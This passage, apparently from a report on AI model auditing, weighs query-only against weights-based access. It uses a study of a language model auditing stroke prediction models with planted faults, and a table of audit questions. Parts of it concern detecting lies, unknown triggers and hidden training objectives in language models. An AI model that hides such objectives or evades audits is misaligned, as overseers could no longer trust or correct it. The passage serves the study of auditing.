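This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box access, along with source code, documentation and internal test results. A company could provide it without revealing any gradients. One team's failure is also too little evidence to conclude that queries can't uncover a hidden objective.

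### Auditing stroke models by queries alone

The strongest recent evidence for queries comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. The models used 25 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, to predict either death or death-or-dependency within six months. The study included eight clean models of four types, including neural networks and gradient-boosted trees.

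They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three faults:

- The model underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as older patients with a particular symptom, by 1 unit of log-odds. For a patient with a true prediction of 50%, this gives 27%.
- The model reversed the effect of an established risk factor.
- The predicted risk jumped up or down by 1 unit of log-odds at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

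OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to send patients' details to the audited model and receive the log-odds, but it couldn't access the weights. The prompt listed the three types of problem but did not state that anyone had planted one.

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, where the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect. A program that Liu and Yang wrote for these faults found all 24 faults, so the task didn't require a language model. But they wrote the program knowing what kinds of fault to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply itself.

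Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check, 655 failed a test they had set in advance, which mostly required an average effect of at least 0.25 log-odds.

| Reports that failed the test | Number |
|---|---|
| Present on average, but too small | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. Even so, 21 of 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem, so an auditor who passed on the list unchecked would report faults in sound models. The planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. The researchers recommend having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it. This requires only more queries.

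Each audit also produced a surrogate formula for the model. On average, these formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for formulas an analyst fitted. The audit formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms instead of 42, so they are harder to read than to test.

Access to the weights barely improved Astra's audits of the two clean neural networks. Its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% from queries alone. Liu and Yang had found the same in an earlier study of simulated networks. But Astra didn't have the weights of any flawed stroke model, so this comparison doesn't show whether weights would help to find a fault.

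Queries may be better than gradients for finding an abrupt jump. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds for every patient aged 70 or over, and we explain the prediction for an 80-year-old from a baseline of 40. The gradient is 0 at every age except at the jump, so integrated gradients computed at evenly spaced points will give age a score of 0. The auditor can tell that something is wrong because the scores won't add up to the change in output, but querying the model at 69 and 71 shows the jump directly. Gradient-boosted trees consist entirely of such jumps, so gradients don't help explain them.

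The conditions favoured auditing by queries. The models had only 25 inputs and returned precise log-odds, and Astra could test many invented patients in one call. The faults were large and of types named in the prompt. An auditor who gets only text from a hosted language model has far less information and may not know what kind of fault to look for.

### Which questions need internals

The evidence suggests that the access an auditor should request depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. Outputs are enough for many of the questions that regulators ask about decisions, if the auditor can send enough queries and knows that the answers come from the deployed model.

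| Audit question | Can outputs settle it? | What attribution can add |
|---|---|---|
| Do outcomes differ between groups? | Yes, with a large enough sample | Very little |
| Would a different postcode change this decision? | Yes | Suggestions of other features to test |
| Does a model of tabular data mistreat a subgroup or contain an arbitrary cut-off? | Often, if the auditor can query it freely | Some clues, but gradients miss jumps |
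| Which words in a long document affected the answer? | Partly, by removing text | A quick list of words to test |
| Does an unknown trigger cause failures? | Only if a query happens to contain it | Little, though gradients can guide a search |
| Did this response come from this input? | Not from one prediction | No tested benefit; activations or a cryptographic proof can help |
| Is this reply a lie? | Yes, if the auditor can check the facts and what the model otherwise answers | No tested benefit; probes use activations |
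| Which part of the network produced the output? | No | Scores for internal components, which need testing |
| Did training give the model a hidden objective? | Unclear; the team with only queries failed | No tested benefit; training data and other tools helped |

Answering questions about the network itself clearly requires access to its internals. The need is less clear for detecting lies and hidden objectives, because success there depended on labelled examples or training data as well as access to the model. In both cases, most of the tools that worked were not feature attribution methods.

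Attribution is most useful when an input has many features and the auditor doesn't know which to test. Removing each word of a 3,000-word document in turn takes 3,001 runs of the model, while a single backward pass can score every word. The auditor can then remove the ten highest-scoring words, one at a time, and see whether the output changes. For a stroke model with 25 inputs, the auditor can test every input with so few queries that attribution saves little.
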